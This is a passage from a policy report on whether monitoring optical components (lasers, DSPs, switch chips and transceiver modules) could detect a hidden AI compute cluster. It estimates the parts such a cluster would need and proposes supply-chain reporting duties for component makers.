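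As with a foundry's DSP wafers, a small error in the estimated share of working chips would hide such an order. TrendForce's forecast for 2026 implies capacity of about 600 million lasers a year. If half the chips on each wafer work, an error of one percentage point in that share equals 12 million lasers, 30 times what the cluster needs. Some wafers also become photodetectors, and a substrate maker's invoice may not show which use a wafer is for.

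Wafer records would be more useful for finding laser factories, which must keep buying wafers. If a company with no known laser business ordered hundreds a month, a monitor would have good reason to ask why. The records could also show how fast China's laser industry is growing. AXT said that revenue from Chinese makers of indium phosphide lasers more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, for the second quarter in a row, and Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* reports another strong increase at the end of the third. Higher prices account for some of that growth, but the figures suggest that Chinese laser production is growing faster than Lumentum's dismissive remarks in August implied. That makes it more likely that a Chinese cluster could do without foreign lasers.

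## Switch chips from Broadcom and Nvidia

A cluster built with Chinese lasers would still need switches, and the chips inside the fastest switches come mostly from American companies. A cluster also needs far fewer switch chips than modules or lasers. If a hidden cluster's 50,000 modules all ran at 800G and plugged into switches, about 390 of Broadcom's newest chips would have enough ports for them.

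### How a switch chip forwards data

Data reaches the chip as PAM4 symbols on parallel lanes, just as it reaches a module's DSP. Circuits at the chip's edge, called SerDes (serializer/deserializers), recover the bits and spread each fast stream over many slower internal wires. The chip's core looks up each packet's destination address in a table of ports. Often several ports lead to the same destination, and the chip picks one, preferably the least busy. The packet waits in the chip's memory until that port is free, and another SerDes sends it out.

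The choice of port matters more in an AI cluster than in an ordinary data center. Accelerators training a model together exchange results at the same time, and none can start the next step until the slowest exchange finishes.

In June 2025 Broadcom launched the Tomahawk 6, which can forward 102.4 terabits a second, twice as much as the Tomahawk 5. Broadcom (2026) announced volume production in March 2026. The chip comes with either 512 lanes at 200G or 1,024 lanes at 100G, and its radix (number of ports) depends on how the switch builder groups these lanes. With 200G lanes, it can have 64 ports at 1.6T, using eight lanes each, or 512 ports at 200G, using one lane each.

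### Why radix decides the number of tiers

Two tiers of Tomahawk 6 switches can connect up to 131,072 accelerators, with one 200G link per accelerator. Each switch in the lower tier, called a leaf, uses half of its 512 ports for accelerators and the other half for links to the upper tier, so all 256 accelerators on a leaf can send data to other leaves at full speed. Each switch in the upper tier, called a spine, can connect to 512 leaves, one per port. The network can therefore have 512 leaves with 256 accelerators each.

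The maximum number of accelerators in a two-tier network is half the square of the switch chip's radix (its number of ports), so halving the radix cuts the maximum to a quarter. A third tier multiplies the maximum by half the radix.

| Chip capacity | Ports at 200G | Most accelerators, two tiers | Most accelerators, three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.6 terabits a second | 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
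| 51.2 terabits a second | 256 | 32,768 | 4,194,304 |
| 102.4 terabits a second | 512 | 131,072 | 33,554,432 |

The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* compares two networks for 131,072 accelerators. The one built with Tomahawk 6 chips needs two tiers and 768 switches, while the one built with 51.2-terabit chips needs three tiers and 2,560 switches. The three-tier network also needs 1.7 times as many transceivers in its upper tiers. Because optics consume about 70 percent of the network's power, the two-tier network draws roughly half as much power as the three-tier one.

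These figures assume one 200G link per accelerator. Peter Del Vecchio, who manages the Tomahawk line at Broadcom, told The Next Platform that designers normally add bandwidth by building several parallel networks, called planes. An accelerator with 800G of bandwidth would connect to four planes, which would raise the two-tier total to 3,072 switches.

The table matters for monitoring because it shows that older chips can also connect a large cluster. Three tiers of 25.6-terabit switches could link half a million accelerators. A high radix saves money and power, but a state hiding a cluster of 30,000 accelerators could do without it. The extra tier would require more switches and modules, and buying them would make the project more visible.

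### Selling chips and selling systems

Broadcom mostly sells its switch chips to other companies, which build the switches. The industry calls these merchant chips, as opposed to chips that an equipment maker designs for its own products. Broadcom is often first to market with a new generation of merchant chips (S&P Global, 2022). *Broadcom Chip Advances Ethernet for AI* (Jander) reports that when Broadcom launched the Tomahawk 6, Arista and Juniper (now part of HPE) said they were adapting it for their switches. Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer, builds switches for cloud companies around merchant chips.

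Broadcom's invoice for a chip may therefore name only Arista or Celestica, and the monitor would have to ask that builder which customer bought the switch. But Broadcom often knows more than its invoices show. Del Vecchio said cloud companies as well as switch builders were pressing Broadcom for the Tomahawk 6, so its sales staff must have some idea of which operators are planning large networks. Some operators also sign contracts with Broadcom directly. A reader comment under IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* quotes a securities filing that describes an agreement for Broadcom to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks, which could run through 2031.

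Nvidia sells three kinds of finished switches. Its Spectrum switches use Ethernet, the standard that most data centers use. Its Quantum switches use InfiniBand, a lower-latency alternative that began in supercomputing and that only Nvidia supplies commercially. Its NVLink switches connect the accelerators inside a rack, such as the 72 in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, and come as part of the rack.

Nvidia's records are thus more likely to name the operator. But Nvidia also sells through distributors and server makers, and Dell sells a switch under its own brand that contains Nvidia's Spectrum-6 chip. In those cases Nvidia's records would end one sale before the operator's purchase, as Broadcom's do.

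A monitor that already tracks Nvidia's accelerators would also find most of the same buyers in records of its switch sales. Customers buy Nvidia's Ethernet platform in a package with its accelerators, according to Brandon Butler, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, cited in Financial Express' *Why Nvidia’s biggest AI win this year may have nothing to do*. The most interesting entries would be exceptions, such as a company that ordered hundreds of AI switches but had no recorded accelerators, which might be connecting smuggled accelerators or ones from another maker. Records of NVLink switches would add almost nothing, since those switches arrive with the accelerators.

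### Who sells the most switches

Market researchers rank switch sellers in different ways, and none of the published rankings measures the sale of chips.

IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching as 1Q26 Market Surges 39.8%* (2026) gives Nvidia 21.5 percent of data center Ethernet switch revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or $2.1 billion out of $10.0 billion. Arista had 20.7 percent. IDC does not state Cisco's share, but it reports that Cisco earned $4.5 billion from Ethernet switches, 60.5 percent of it outside data centers. That leaves about $1.8 billion from data centers, or 18 percent of the market. Together the three companies had about 60 percent, and they were the three largest vendors provided that no contract manufacturer sold more than Cisco. Morgan's *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* (2026) notes that IDC no longer publishes figures for contract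 manufacturers, so Morgan had to estimate them.

Dell'Oro Group, another research firm, ranks sales for AI back-end networks separately. *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026) puts the combined share of Celestica and Nvidia at about 50 percent of Ethernet sales in these networks in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Dell'Oro ranked Celestica first, Nvidia close behind, Arista third and Cisco fourth, but its announcement gives no percentages. The latest public figure for the top three is from a year earlier. *InfiniBand Switch Sales Surged in 2Q 2025, While Ethernet Maintains Market Lead* (2025) puts the combined share of Celestica, Nvidia and Arista at nearly two-thirds.

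| Measure | Period | Leading sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Data center Ethernet switch revenue (IDC) | First quarter of 2026 | Nvidia 21.5%, Arista 20.7%, Cisco about 18% |
| AI back-end Ethernet switch sales (Dell’Oro) | Full year 2025 | Celestica and Nvidia, about 50% together |
| AI back-end Ethernet switch sales (Dell’Oro) | Second quarter of 2025 | Celestica, Nvidia and Arista, nearly two-thirds together |
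| AI back-end Ethernet switch sales (Dell’Oro) | Second quarter of 2026 | Celestica, Nvidia, Arista, Cisco, in that order |

These rankings leave out InfiniBand, which still accounted for up to a third of switch sales in AI clusters in 2025. Nvidia reported $14.8 billion of data center networking revenue in its latest quarter at the time, about seven times what IDC counted. IDC's figure includes only Ethernet switches, not network cards, cables or Nvidia's other two kinds of switch. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders that the company's Ethernet platform was larger than those of all its peers combined. IDC's figures don't support that, although he may have been counting products that IDC leaves out.

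A monitor should also be cautious about year-to-year changes in these numbers. IDC says Nvidia's Ethernet switch revenue grew 192.7 percent to $2.1 billion, which implies about $0.7 billion a year earlier. But IDC (2025) had reported $1.46 billion for that earlier quarter, so the firm appears to have since halved its estimate. A broker's summary reposted by the investment platform Longport ranks Arista, Cisco and Celestica as the top three in data center switching in early 2026. It puts Celestica's share at 13.2 percent, so Nvidia's would be lower than that, far below IDC's figure.

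Revenue also lags behind deliveries. Companies defer revenue when, for example, a customer has yet to accept the equipment, so a cluster could be running before its switches appear in the seller's revenue. Dell'Oro thinks Arista would have been closer to the leaders if its deferred revenue had been counted. Revenue rises with prices too, and Morgan attributes a good part of the recent growth to more expensive components, especially memory. A monitor would need the dates and quantities of shipments instead.

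### The 70 to 90 percent estimate for Broadcom

Investors often say that Broadcom supplies 70 to 90 percent of the switch chips in cloud data centers. The Machine Behind AI's *Networking Silicon, Switches & DPUs*, an online guide to the AI industry, gives the same range. It is not a strong source, since it also says the Tomahawk 6 shipped in volume in 2025, months before Broadcom announced volume production. A search did not find the original source of the range.

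The oldest traceable estimate in this range comes from Harlan Sur, an analyst at JPMorgan. Introducing a Broadcom investor event in January 2021, he said his team estimated the company's share of switching and routing chips in cloud and data center networks at more than 80 percent, according to a transcript on GuruFocus (2021). In June 2024 he put Broadcom's share at 80 percent. Benzinga's *Broadcom's Cutting-Edge AI Networking Technology Leaves Nvidia, Marvell, Cisco Behind* describes that market as Ethernet switching and routing chips for data centers and AI, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Neither account explains how he calculated the share.

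Nvidia has grown since then. Financial Express reports that its share of data center Ethernet switches rose from below 4 percent to 21.5 percent in two years. Since Nvidia uses its own chips, switches with Broadcom chips could make up at most 78.5 percent of that market by revenue. If Cisco also used only its own chips, the maximum would be about 61 percent, and Huawei and Marvell's customers would account for some of that.

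Broadcom's share of chips could be higher than its share of switch revenue, because cloud companies probably pay less for a contract manufacturer's switch than other customers pay for a branded one. Its share could also reach 80 or 90 percent if only merchant chips are counted. But 90 percent no longer looks plausible for all data center Ethernet switches. A monitor that relied on Broadcom alone would miss a fifth or more of that market, and all of InfiniBand.

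### Other designers

Cisco is the most credible alternative to Broadcom and Nvidia. Its Silicon One G300, announced in February 2026, matches the Tomahawk 6 at 102.4 terabits a second, with 512 lanes at 200G. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometer process, and Cisco uses it in its own switches. Cisco claims that the G300 can connect 128,000 accelerators and, based on simulations, finish jobs 28 percent sooner than a network that doesn't choose its paths well. Cisco's sales to AI clusters are growing quickly, and Dell'Oro found that it gained more share than any other vendor in the second quarter of 2026. Longport's summary attributes much of the growth to Meta, which uses Cisco switches as leaves in an 800G network.

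When the Tomahawk 6 came out, The Next Platform expected Cisco and Nvidia to match it, then Marvell with its Teralynx line, then Xsight Labs, an Israeli start-up, and eventually Huawei. The Machine Behind AI lists Marvell's Teralynx 10 at 51.2 terabits a second, enough to connect more than 32,000 accelerators with two tiers of switches. Neither Marvell nor Xsight appears in the vendor rankings, which count finished switches. Several of the ranked companies could be using their chips, so a monitor would have to ask the chip designers or the switch builders.

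Cisco and Marvell are based in California, like Broadcom and Nvidia, so an operator who changed suppliers among these four would still be buying from companies under the same government. Buying from Xsight would add another jurisdiction, but a foundry would still have to make the chips.

Huawei is the exception. According to IDC, it had $895 million of Ethernet switch revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or 5.8 percent of a world market that includes office networks. IDC does not say how much of that revenue came from data centers. American restrictions cover switch chips as well as accelerators, according to The Next Platform, and since 2020 they have confined Huawei's chip division to SMIC, a Chinese foundry. SMIC's best process in mid-2025 was 7 nanometers. TSMC made the Tomahawk 5 on a 5-nanometer process, so Huawei would have trouble copying that chip at the same size and power.

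Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, which forwards 25.6 terabits a second, used a 7-nanometer process. If Huawei can design a similar chip for SMIC to make, two tiers of these switches could connect about 8,000 accelerators, and three tiers more than 500,000. The switches would be less efficient than current American ones, but good enough for one hidden cluster. The cluster could also use chips from other Chinese designers, such as Centec in Suzhou, though it is uncertain how many fast chips they could supply.

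The Next Platform reports that cloud companies in the United States and China tested a version of Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 with co-packaged optics. Chips that Broadcom sold in China before any agreement existed could stay in use for years, and the only way to learn how many there are would be to check its old sales records.

### Networks with fewer switch chips

Every new generation reduces the number of chips a network needs. A single Tomahawk 6 provides 128 ports of 800G. Providing the same number in one box with Tomahawk 5 chips, which have 64 such ports each, takes six chips. Four of them split their ports between external connections and links to the other two, which connect the four to each other. A monitor estimating a cluster's size from its number of switch chips would have to know their generation.

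Designers can also use fewer switches by giving each leaf fewer links up than down. Traffic between leaves then becomes congested when every accelerator sends at once. The congestion may be tolerable if the software keeps most communication within a leaf.

Google goes further by linking accelerators directly. In the system built around its fourth-generation accelerator, the TPU (tensor processing unit), each chip connects to six neighbors in a three-dimensional grid, two in each dimension. The grid wraps around, so a chip on one face connects to the chip on the opposite face. Chips forward data to distant chips themselves. This takes several steps, but training usually follows regular patterns in which each chip exchanges data mostly with its neighbors.

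The system has 4,096 accelerators in 64 blocks of 4 × 4 × 4. Copper links the chips within a block. Each block has six faces with 16 chips each, so 96 optical links leave it, or 6,144 in total. These run to 48 optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fiber to another. The mirrors connect blocks into the grid that a job needs, and can replace a failed block with a spare. An optical circuit switch doesn't read addresses and contains no switch ASIC, so it can carry faster signals when Google upgrades the modules.

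A hidden cluster built this way would not appear in records of switch chips for its main network, but it would still need lasers and modules for the links between blocks. Its owner would also need accelerators with enough direct links, and software that arranges the work to suit the grid. So the owner could not simply plug in smuggled Nvidia accelerators, which normally connect through NVLink switches within a rack and network cards beyond it. A state with its own accelerator design would have more freedom to build such a cluster.

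A monitor could add optical circuit switches to its list. Lumentum and Coherent sell them, and far fewer companies buy them than buy Ethernet switches.

Tomahawk 6 chips can also connect up to 512 accelerators to each other in a single step, which Nvidia does with NVLink. Dell'Oro expects sales of Ethernet switches for this purpose to begin in the second half of 2026. Once they do, a large order for switch chips may be for a large cluster or a smaller one with very fast links between accelerators.

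### How much demand comes from outside AI

Dell'Oro found that spending on switches for AI back-end networks exceeded spending on front-end networks, which connect servers to users and storage, for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. According to Longport's summary, the back-end share was about 38 percent in the first quarter, up from 26 percent a year earlier. The difference is too large for one quarter of growth, so the two sources may define the market differently, for example by including or excluding InfiniBand.

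Some of the demand for front-end switches comes from AI. IEEE ComSoc reports that Dell'Oro expects AI to account for more than half of the growth in front-end switch sales over the next few years, because services that run AI models for users also need larger front-end networks. These switches may be in the same building as a cluster or in one with no accelerators.

Port speed separates the two kinds of demand better. IDC attributes 35.8 percent of data center Ethernet switch revenue in the first quarter, or about $3.6 billion, to 800G switches. If 38 percent of the $10.0 billion market went to back-end networks, they accounted for about $3.8 billion. Dell'Oro says 800G switches made up the vast majority of back-end sales in recent quarters. If that means 80 to 90 percent, back-end networks accounted for $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion of 800G revenue, leaving little for anything else. This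 calculation mixes three firms' definitions, and one of the figures comes from an unsigned repost, but it suggests that operators bought most 800G switches for AI clusters.

Another 34.1 percent of revenue came from 200G and 400G switches, which serve both ordinary cloud data centers and older AI clusters. Chinese clusters limited to 100G and 400G modules would be in this group, where a monitor would have the most trouble telling them from ordinary data centers.

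A rule based on port speed would be easy to avoid because a builder can divide a Tomahawk 6 into 512 slower ports. A threshold based on the chip's capacity, such as 51.2 terabits a second, would cover it in any configuration. Broadcom already separates its AI orders from the rest. On an earnings call, its chief executive, Hock Tan, put the backlog for AI switches at more than $10 billion. A monitor could ask Broadcom to classify each customer's orders this way, though the company would have to rely partly on what customers tell it.

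### Whose records to collect

The top four sellers of Ethernet switches for AI clusters, Celestica, Nvidia, Arista and Cisco, are all in North America, unlike the largest module makers. American or Canadian authorities can demand the switch sellers' records, and these companies usually know who bought the switch. A monitor therefore has less reason to go upstream to the chip makers.

Switch vendors sometimes know where their switches are installed, because a vendor that promises to replace a faulty switch within hours needs the address. Large cloud companies tend to keep their own spares, so the vendor may know only a warehouse address.

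The chip designers' records would mainly help a monitor find switch manufacturers it had overlooked. Broadcom's customer list would include small manufacturers missing from market rankings, and an order for 400 fast chips from an unfamiliar company would be a good reason to ask questions. An auditor could also compare chip deliveries with reported switch sales, just as it could compare DSP deliveries with module sales.

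Such checks are more practical for switch chips than for the parts inside modules because there are fewer of them. If all 42 million fast modules shipped in 2025 had filled ports on 51.2-terabit chips, they would have needed between 330,000 and 660,000 chips, depending on the mix of 400G and 800G. The true number will differ because some modules plug into network cards and some switches use smaller chips. A monitor could plausibly record a serial number for each of several hundred thousand chips, but doing the same for tens of millions of DSPs or hundreds of millions of lasers would be much harder.

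TSMC's records would have the same limits for switch chips as for DSPs. If a switch chip measured 800 square millimeters (a size chosen for illustration) and half the chips worked, producing 400 working chips would take only about a dozen wafers.

None of these records would cover a cluster in China that used Huawei switches with chips from SMIC. To find it, a monitor would have to track the parts that Chinese companies still buy abroad, such as high-speed DSPs, but a cluster with linear-drive modules or slower links might not need those either.

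## The layers compared on one hypothetical cluster

Most hidden clusters would need modules, DSPs, lasers and switch chips, and the layout of the network determines how many of each. Suppose a company hides 50,000 accelerators at one site. Each accelerator has one 800G port, and each switch contains one chip with 128 ports at that speed. Edgecore, a Taiwanese switch maker, sells such a switch with a Tomahawk 6 chip, according to Converge Digest's *Edgecore Debuts First 102.4 Tbps Open Switches for AI Fabrics* (2026). Every link is optical, and the network has no oversubscription, meaning every switch below the top tier has as much bandwidth going up as going down.

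With 128 ports per chip, two tiers connect at most 8,192 accelerators, so the cluster needs a third.

### Counting the parts

Each of the N accelerators has one link to a leaf switch, which makes N links. Without oversubscription, the leaves have as many links to the middle tier as to accelerators, which adds another N. The same reasoning gives N links between the middle and top tiers, so the total is 3N, or 150,000 links.

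Every link has a module at each end, so the cluster needs 6N modules, or 300,000. Network cards hold 50,000 of them and switches hold the rest. At six modules per accelerator, an order of 50,000 modules would serve only about 8,300 accelerators.

The cluster needs 5N/k switch chips, or about 1,950, where k is the number of ports on a chip. The leaves and the middle tier each need N ports facing down and N facing up. The top tier needs only N because it has nothing above it, which brings the total to 5N ports.

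These formulas match published designs. For the standard three-tier layout, called a fat tree, *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) gives k³/4 accelerators and k³/2 links between switches. That is two links per accelerator, or three counting the accelerator's own link. By the same reasoning, a two-tier network needs 3N/k chips. For 131,072 accelerators, three tiers of 256-port chips need 2,560 chips and two tiers of 512-port chips need 768, a ratio of 3.3, which matches the figure The Next Platform reports.

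*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a 10,000-GPU system built by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its network has two zones of 800 ports each, and the paper's figures imply 40-port switches. The three-tier formula gives 200 switches for 1,600 ports, which also matches the paper's count for that design.

Each module has one DSP, so the cluster needs 300,000 DSPs. If each 800G module has four 200G EMLs, the cluster also needs 1.2 million lasers. With 100G lanes, it would need 2.4 million.

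Silicon photonics modules would need 300,000 CW lasers if each laser supplies four lanes, or 600,000 if it supplies two. The same cluster could therefore contain from 300,000 to 2.4 million lasers, depending on the module design. Modules with and without silicon photonics are both common. LightCounting expects silicon photonics to make up about half of module sales in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI 資料中心拚高速互連！台廠光通訊供應鏈吃補*, a Taiwanese news report.

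The cluster's 1.2 million EMLs would require buying only 34 six-inch indium phosphide wafers, assuming the chip size used earlier and that half the chips work.

### Networks that use fewer parts

Few operators would build this network exactly as described, and most changes would reduce the number of parts. Copper cables could replace the optical links between accelerators and nearby leaf switches, and Converge Digest's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6* lists longer copper reach as one of the chip's selling points. An operator could also give each leaf half as many links up as down and accept some congestion.

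Another option is to split each 800G port among four parallel 200G networks, each of which needs only two tiers. Together the four networks use 4N modules and 3N/k chips, with N and k counted at 800G.

Google's directly linked accelerators need even fewer modules. GMT8 Press cites a TrendForce estimate that nearly 4 million of Google's accelerators will need over 6 million fast modules in 2026, or about 1.5 each.

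DeepSeek saved even more by having the eight GPUs in each of its roughly 1,250 servers share one network port. It also connected its two zones with a limited number of links instead of a full third tier, which cut the number of switches from 200 to 122. With the same port sharing, a cluster of 50,000 accelerators would need 6,250 ports, few enough for two tiers.

| Network for 50,000 accelerators | Modules | Switch chips |
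|---|---|---|
| Three full tiers, all optical | 300,000 | 1,950 |
| Copper between accelerators and leaf switches | 200,000 | 1,950 |
| Half as many links up from each leaf as down | 200,000 | 1,170 |
| Four separate two-tier networks at 200G | 200,000 | 1,170 |
| Direct links, as in Google's clusters | 75,000 | None in the main network |
| One port for every eight accelerators | 25,000 | 150 |

DeepSeek's GPUs were A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Newer accelerators calculate much faster, so they would spend more of their time waiting on a network with so little bandwidth. A state that cared more about secrecy than speed might still accept the slowdown, and a monitor would then be looking for a twelfth as many modules.

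In 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：預估2027年AI網通與互連產值將達2,798億美元*, TrendForce expects that network spending will not rise in proportion to AI chip shipments, because spending depends on the network's layout, switches and network card bandwidth. A monitor who knows how many accelerators a declared site has would therefore also need to know its network design to judge whether its module orders are reasonable.

### Shares of world output

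The all-optical three-tier network is the easiest of these to detect. TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) forecast that shipments of modules at 800G and above would rise from 24 million in 2025 to nearly 63 million in 2026. The cluster's 300,000 modules would be about 0.5 percent of the 2026 figure.

That forecast is consistent with other estimates. TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) expects more than 92 million transceivers of all kinds in 2026, and LEDinside reports TrendForce's estimate that modules at 800G and above will exceed 60 percent of shipments. For 2025, Cignal AI expected over 20 million 800G modules, while TrendForce's 24 million also includes 1.6T modules.

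The only usable figure for lasers is TrendForce's forecast of 2026 capacity, which comes to about 608 million EMLs and CW lasers a year. The cluster's 1.2 million EMLs are 0.2 percent of that. If capacity reaches that level only late in the year, the share is closer to 0.3 percent. The CW version would use 0.05 to 0.1 percent.

No reliable count of DSPs exists, but MaxLinear's figures allow a rough estimate. Its chief financial officer, Steve Litchfield, put the company's share of the optical market at 5 to 7 percent in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *MaxLinear Sees Data Center Optical Orders Stretching Into 2028*. The company forecasts about $260 million of optical revenue and earns $35 to $45 from each 800G DSP. At those prices, the cluster's 300,000 DSPs would cost $10.5 million to $13.5 million, or 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the market implied by Litchfield's estimate and the revenue forecast.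 He may have measured the market differently, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

A search found no yearly count of switch chips, but port forecasts give a rough range. In July 2025 Dell'Oro Group expected nearly 90 million ports at 800G and 1.6T in front-end networks over five years, and more than three times as many in back-end networks. Together, that averages about 72 million ports a year. At 64 to 128 ports per chip, those ports would require 560,000 to 1.1 million chips a year. The cluster's 1,950 chips are 0.2 to 0.3 percent of that total.

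The result is similar for accelerators. The research firm DIGITIMES expects shipments of high-end accelerators to grow 64.5 percent to 25.95 million in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*. This implies about 15.8 million in 2026.

| Part | Number in the cluster | World supply in a year | Cluster's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 50,000 | 15.8 million | 0.3% |
| 800G modules | 300,000 | 63 million at 800G and above | 0.5% |
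| DSPs | 300,000 | Rough estimate from MaxLinear's share | 0.2–0.4% |
| EMLs | 1.2 million | Capacity for 608 million, including CW lasers | 0.2% |
| CW lasers | 300,000–600,000 | Same | 0.05–0.1% |
| Switch chips | 1,950 | 0.56–1.1 million | 0.2–0.3% |

### Why a surge in sales would not show

A monitor who moves upstream usually has fewer firms to watch, but the cluster does not become a larger share of what those firms sell. If every fast module contains one DSP, the world's 63 million modules need 63 million DSPs and the cluster's 300,000 modules need 300,000, so the cluster's share is 0.5 percent at both stages. If every module contains four lasers, the cluster's order and the world total are both four times as large, and the share is the same. The percentages in the table differ mainly because analysts count different things, such as capacity instead of shipments.

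The cluster's modules would make up 0.5 percent of world shipments in 2026, a change too small to notice in a market growing this fast. Goldman Sachs recently raised its forecast of 2027 demand for modules at 800G and above by 39 percent, to 144 million, according to a Chinese news report (卜, *高盛大幅上修27/28年光模块需求，称供应链紧张将是明年最大出货瓶颈*). The revision alone added about 40 million modules, enough for more than 130 such clusters. Even if a monitor could predict 2026 shipments to within 5 percent, the prediction could still be off by about 3 million modules, enough to connect more than 500,000 accelerators.

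Switch sales are just as volatile. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) attributes part of the growth to Ethernet switches that link accelerators into tightly connected groups. Suppliers only began sending out samples of 1.6T switches in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. Shipments passed one million 1.6T ports in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026).

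A hidden cluster would stand out more among those new products. If all its switch ports were 1.6T, it would need 125,000 of them, about an eighth of one million. But its owner could avoid this by buying the 800G switches that others were already using.

During a shortage, a secret order might not raise total sales. Dell'Oro Group expects the switch market to remain short of supply for at least one to two years, and manufacturers told Goldman Sachs that a lack of DSPs, lasers and circuit boards could limit module shipments in 2027. If a factory is already selling everything it can make, sending 300,000 modules to a hidden site would delay another customer's order, and the monitor would see only normal sales and that late delivery.

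Sales of the cluster's DSPs would equal 4 to 5 percent of MaxLinear's forecast optical revenue, but an established assembler could hide the order more easily. Dongshan Precision, a Chinese laser and module maker, has reserved 10 million DSPs for 2027, according to 卜, and the cluster would need only 3 percent of that number.

A monitor therefore has to trace nearly every individual part to its buyer and site. If it traced 99 percent of the 63 million modules, the remaining 1 percent would still be enough for two of these clusters. It would have to trace more than about 99.5 percent to leave too few for one. Partial tracing would still help, because the owner would have to find sellers whose parts the monitor could not follow.

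Manufacturers told Goldman Sachs that customers install every module they receive and don't stockpile any. If so, a monitor should be suspicious of modules that don't turn up at a declared site. But the manufacturers want to persuade investors that demand is real, and some spare modules surely sit in warehouses.

Payments would be harder to trace further upstream because they would be smaller. TrendForce expects the market for AI transceivers to reach $26 billion in 2026. Dividing that by 63 million fast modules gives about $410 each, so the cluster's modules would cost about $120 million. Its DSPs would cost about $12 million. Its indium phosphide wafers would cost about $170,000 at the June price, too little for a bank to treat as unusual.

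### The layers against the five tests

An auditor could track the cluster's 1,950 switch chips individually, but would probably have to track its 1.2 million lasers in batches. DSPs are more useful for checking Chinese module makers, which depend on them. Dongshan Precision already mass-produces 200G EMLs, but a DSP shortage limits how many it can ship.

That example also weakens the case for monitoring lasers, because it shows that a Chinese company can now make the most difficult type. The same interviews cast doubt on Counterpoint's report that export controls limit the largest Chinese cloud companies to 100G and 400G modules. Manufacturers expect Chinese demand to exceed 50 million modules, mostly 800G and 400G. A secret Chinese cluster could therefore use 800G modules without looking unusual, and its 300,000 modules would be at most 0.6 percent of domestic demand.

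Broadcom sells parts at three of the layers. Particle.news' *Broadcom Ramps AI Infrastructure With 102.4 Tbps Switch Shipments* lists its Tomahawk 6 switch chip alongside the Taurus DSP and a new EML. A single request to an American company could therefore produce records of all three parts. As with a merged Marvell and Lumentum, though, an auditor could not use one set of records as an independent check on another. The parts also go to different customers, so Broadcom may be unable to tell that they ended up in the same building.

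| Layer | Top-three share | Where the main suppliers are | Ways to avoid the part | Sales before the operator has it | Demand from outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 51–62% | Mostly China | Copper for short links; co-packaged optics | One or two | Large overall, smaller at 800G and above |
| DSPs | No sound figure; Marvell and Broadcom lead | United States | Linear-drive modules; older, slower modules | Two or more | As for modules, plus copper cables with DSPs |
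| Lasers | 72% for EMLs; 56–74% for CW lasers; 55% combined | United States, Japan, Taiwan | Switching between EMLs and CW lasers; VCSELs for short links | Two or more | Unmeasured; telecom probably small |
| Indium phosphide wafers | About 90% | Japan; China, through AXT's subsidiary | VCSELs, which use gallium arsenide | Three or more | Unmeasured; includes telecom lasers |
| Switch chips | No figure for chips; about 60% for finished data center Ethernet switches | United States; Huawei in China | Older chips and an extra tier; direct links between accelerators | Two or more; one if Nvidia sells the switch directly | Small at 800G, larger at 200G and 400G |

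## What a reporting duty on component makers would require

Companies would have to report on a schedule and in a common format, because a monitor that has to trace nearly every module cannot rely on suppliers answering occasional questions. The monitor would also need the right to check the reports.

### Who would report what

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, already works this way with uranium and plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the agency tracks declared nuclear material through each facility, a practice called material accountancy. The agency checks these accounts with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images.

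Optical parts could be tracked by accounting, because whatever enters a factory must leave it, stay in stock or end up as scrap. Each quarter, companies at every stage of the supply chain would report how many parts they received, shipped, held in stock and scrapped.

| Company | What it would report | What the monitor would compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of DSPs, lasers and switch chips | Units made, scrapped and shipped, by part number and customer | Foundry and packaging totals; builders' receipts |
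| Builders of modules and switches | Parts received, products built, scrap, stock, buyers and delivery addresses | Part makers' shipments; buyers' receipts |
| Distributors and resellers | Units received and resold, with the next buyer | Reports on both sides of them |
| Data center operators | Equipment received, installed and held as spares at each site | Builders' and resellers' shipments |

The seller and the buyer would both report every sale. If a module builder left out a delivery of DSPs, its report would not match its supplier's, so hiding the delivery would require both companies to cooperate. Before the first report, each company would count its stock and submit a parts list for every product, so that the reports could be compared.

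Fewer than 20 companies make most of the world's fast DSPs, data center lasers and switch chips, so a reporting duty on them alone could start quickly. But the monitor would get delivery addresses only once builders, distributors and operators reported too.

Resellers would be the hardest group to include. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), only a few large distributors handle Nvidia's accelerators, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and they rarely sell to the final customer. They supply resellers, which are mostly small firms spread around the world. If modules and switches take a similar route, a monitor could follow the distributors' sales through a handful of companies but would struggle to follow the resellers' sales.

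The duty would also need a minimum purchase size. Baker and colleagues suggest that a chain-of-custody scheme for AI chips could exempt users of small quantities. If purchases below 500 modules were exempt, the buyer of the hypothetical cluster's 300,000 modules would need more than 600 separate purchases to stay out of the records.

### How a gap would show

Suppose an assembler makes only 800G modules, each with one DSP and four EMLs. The table shows its invented accounts for one quarter.

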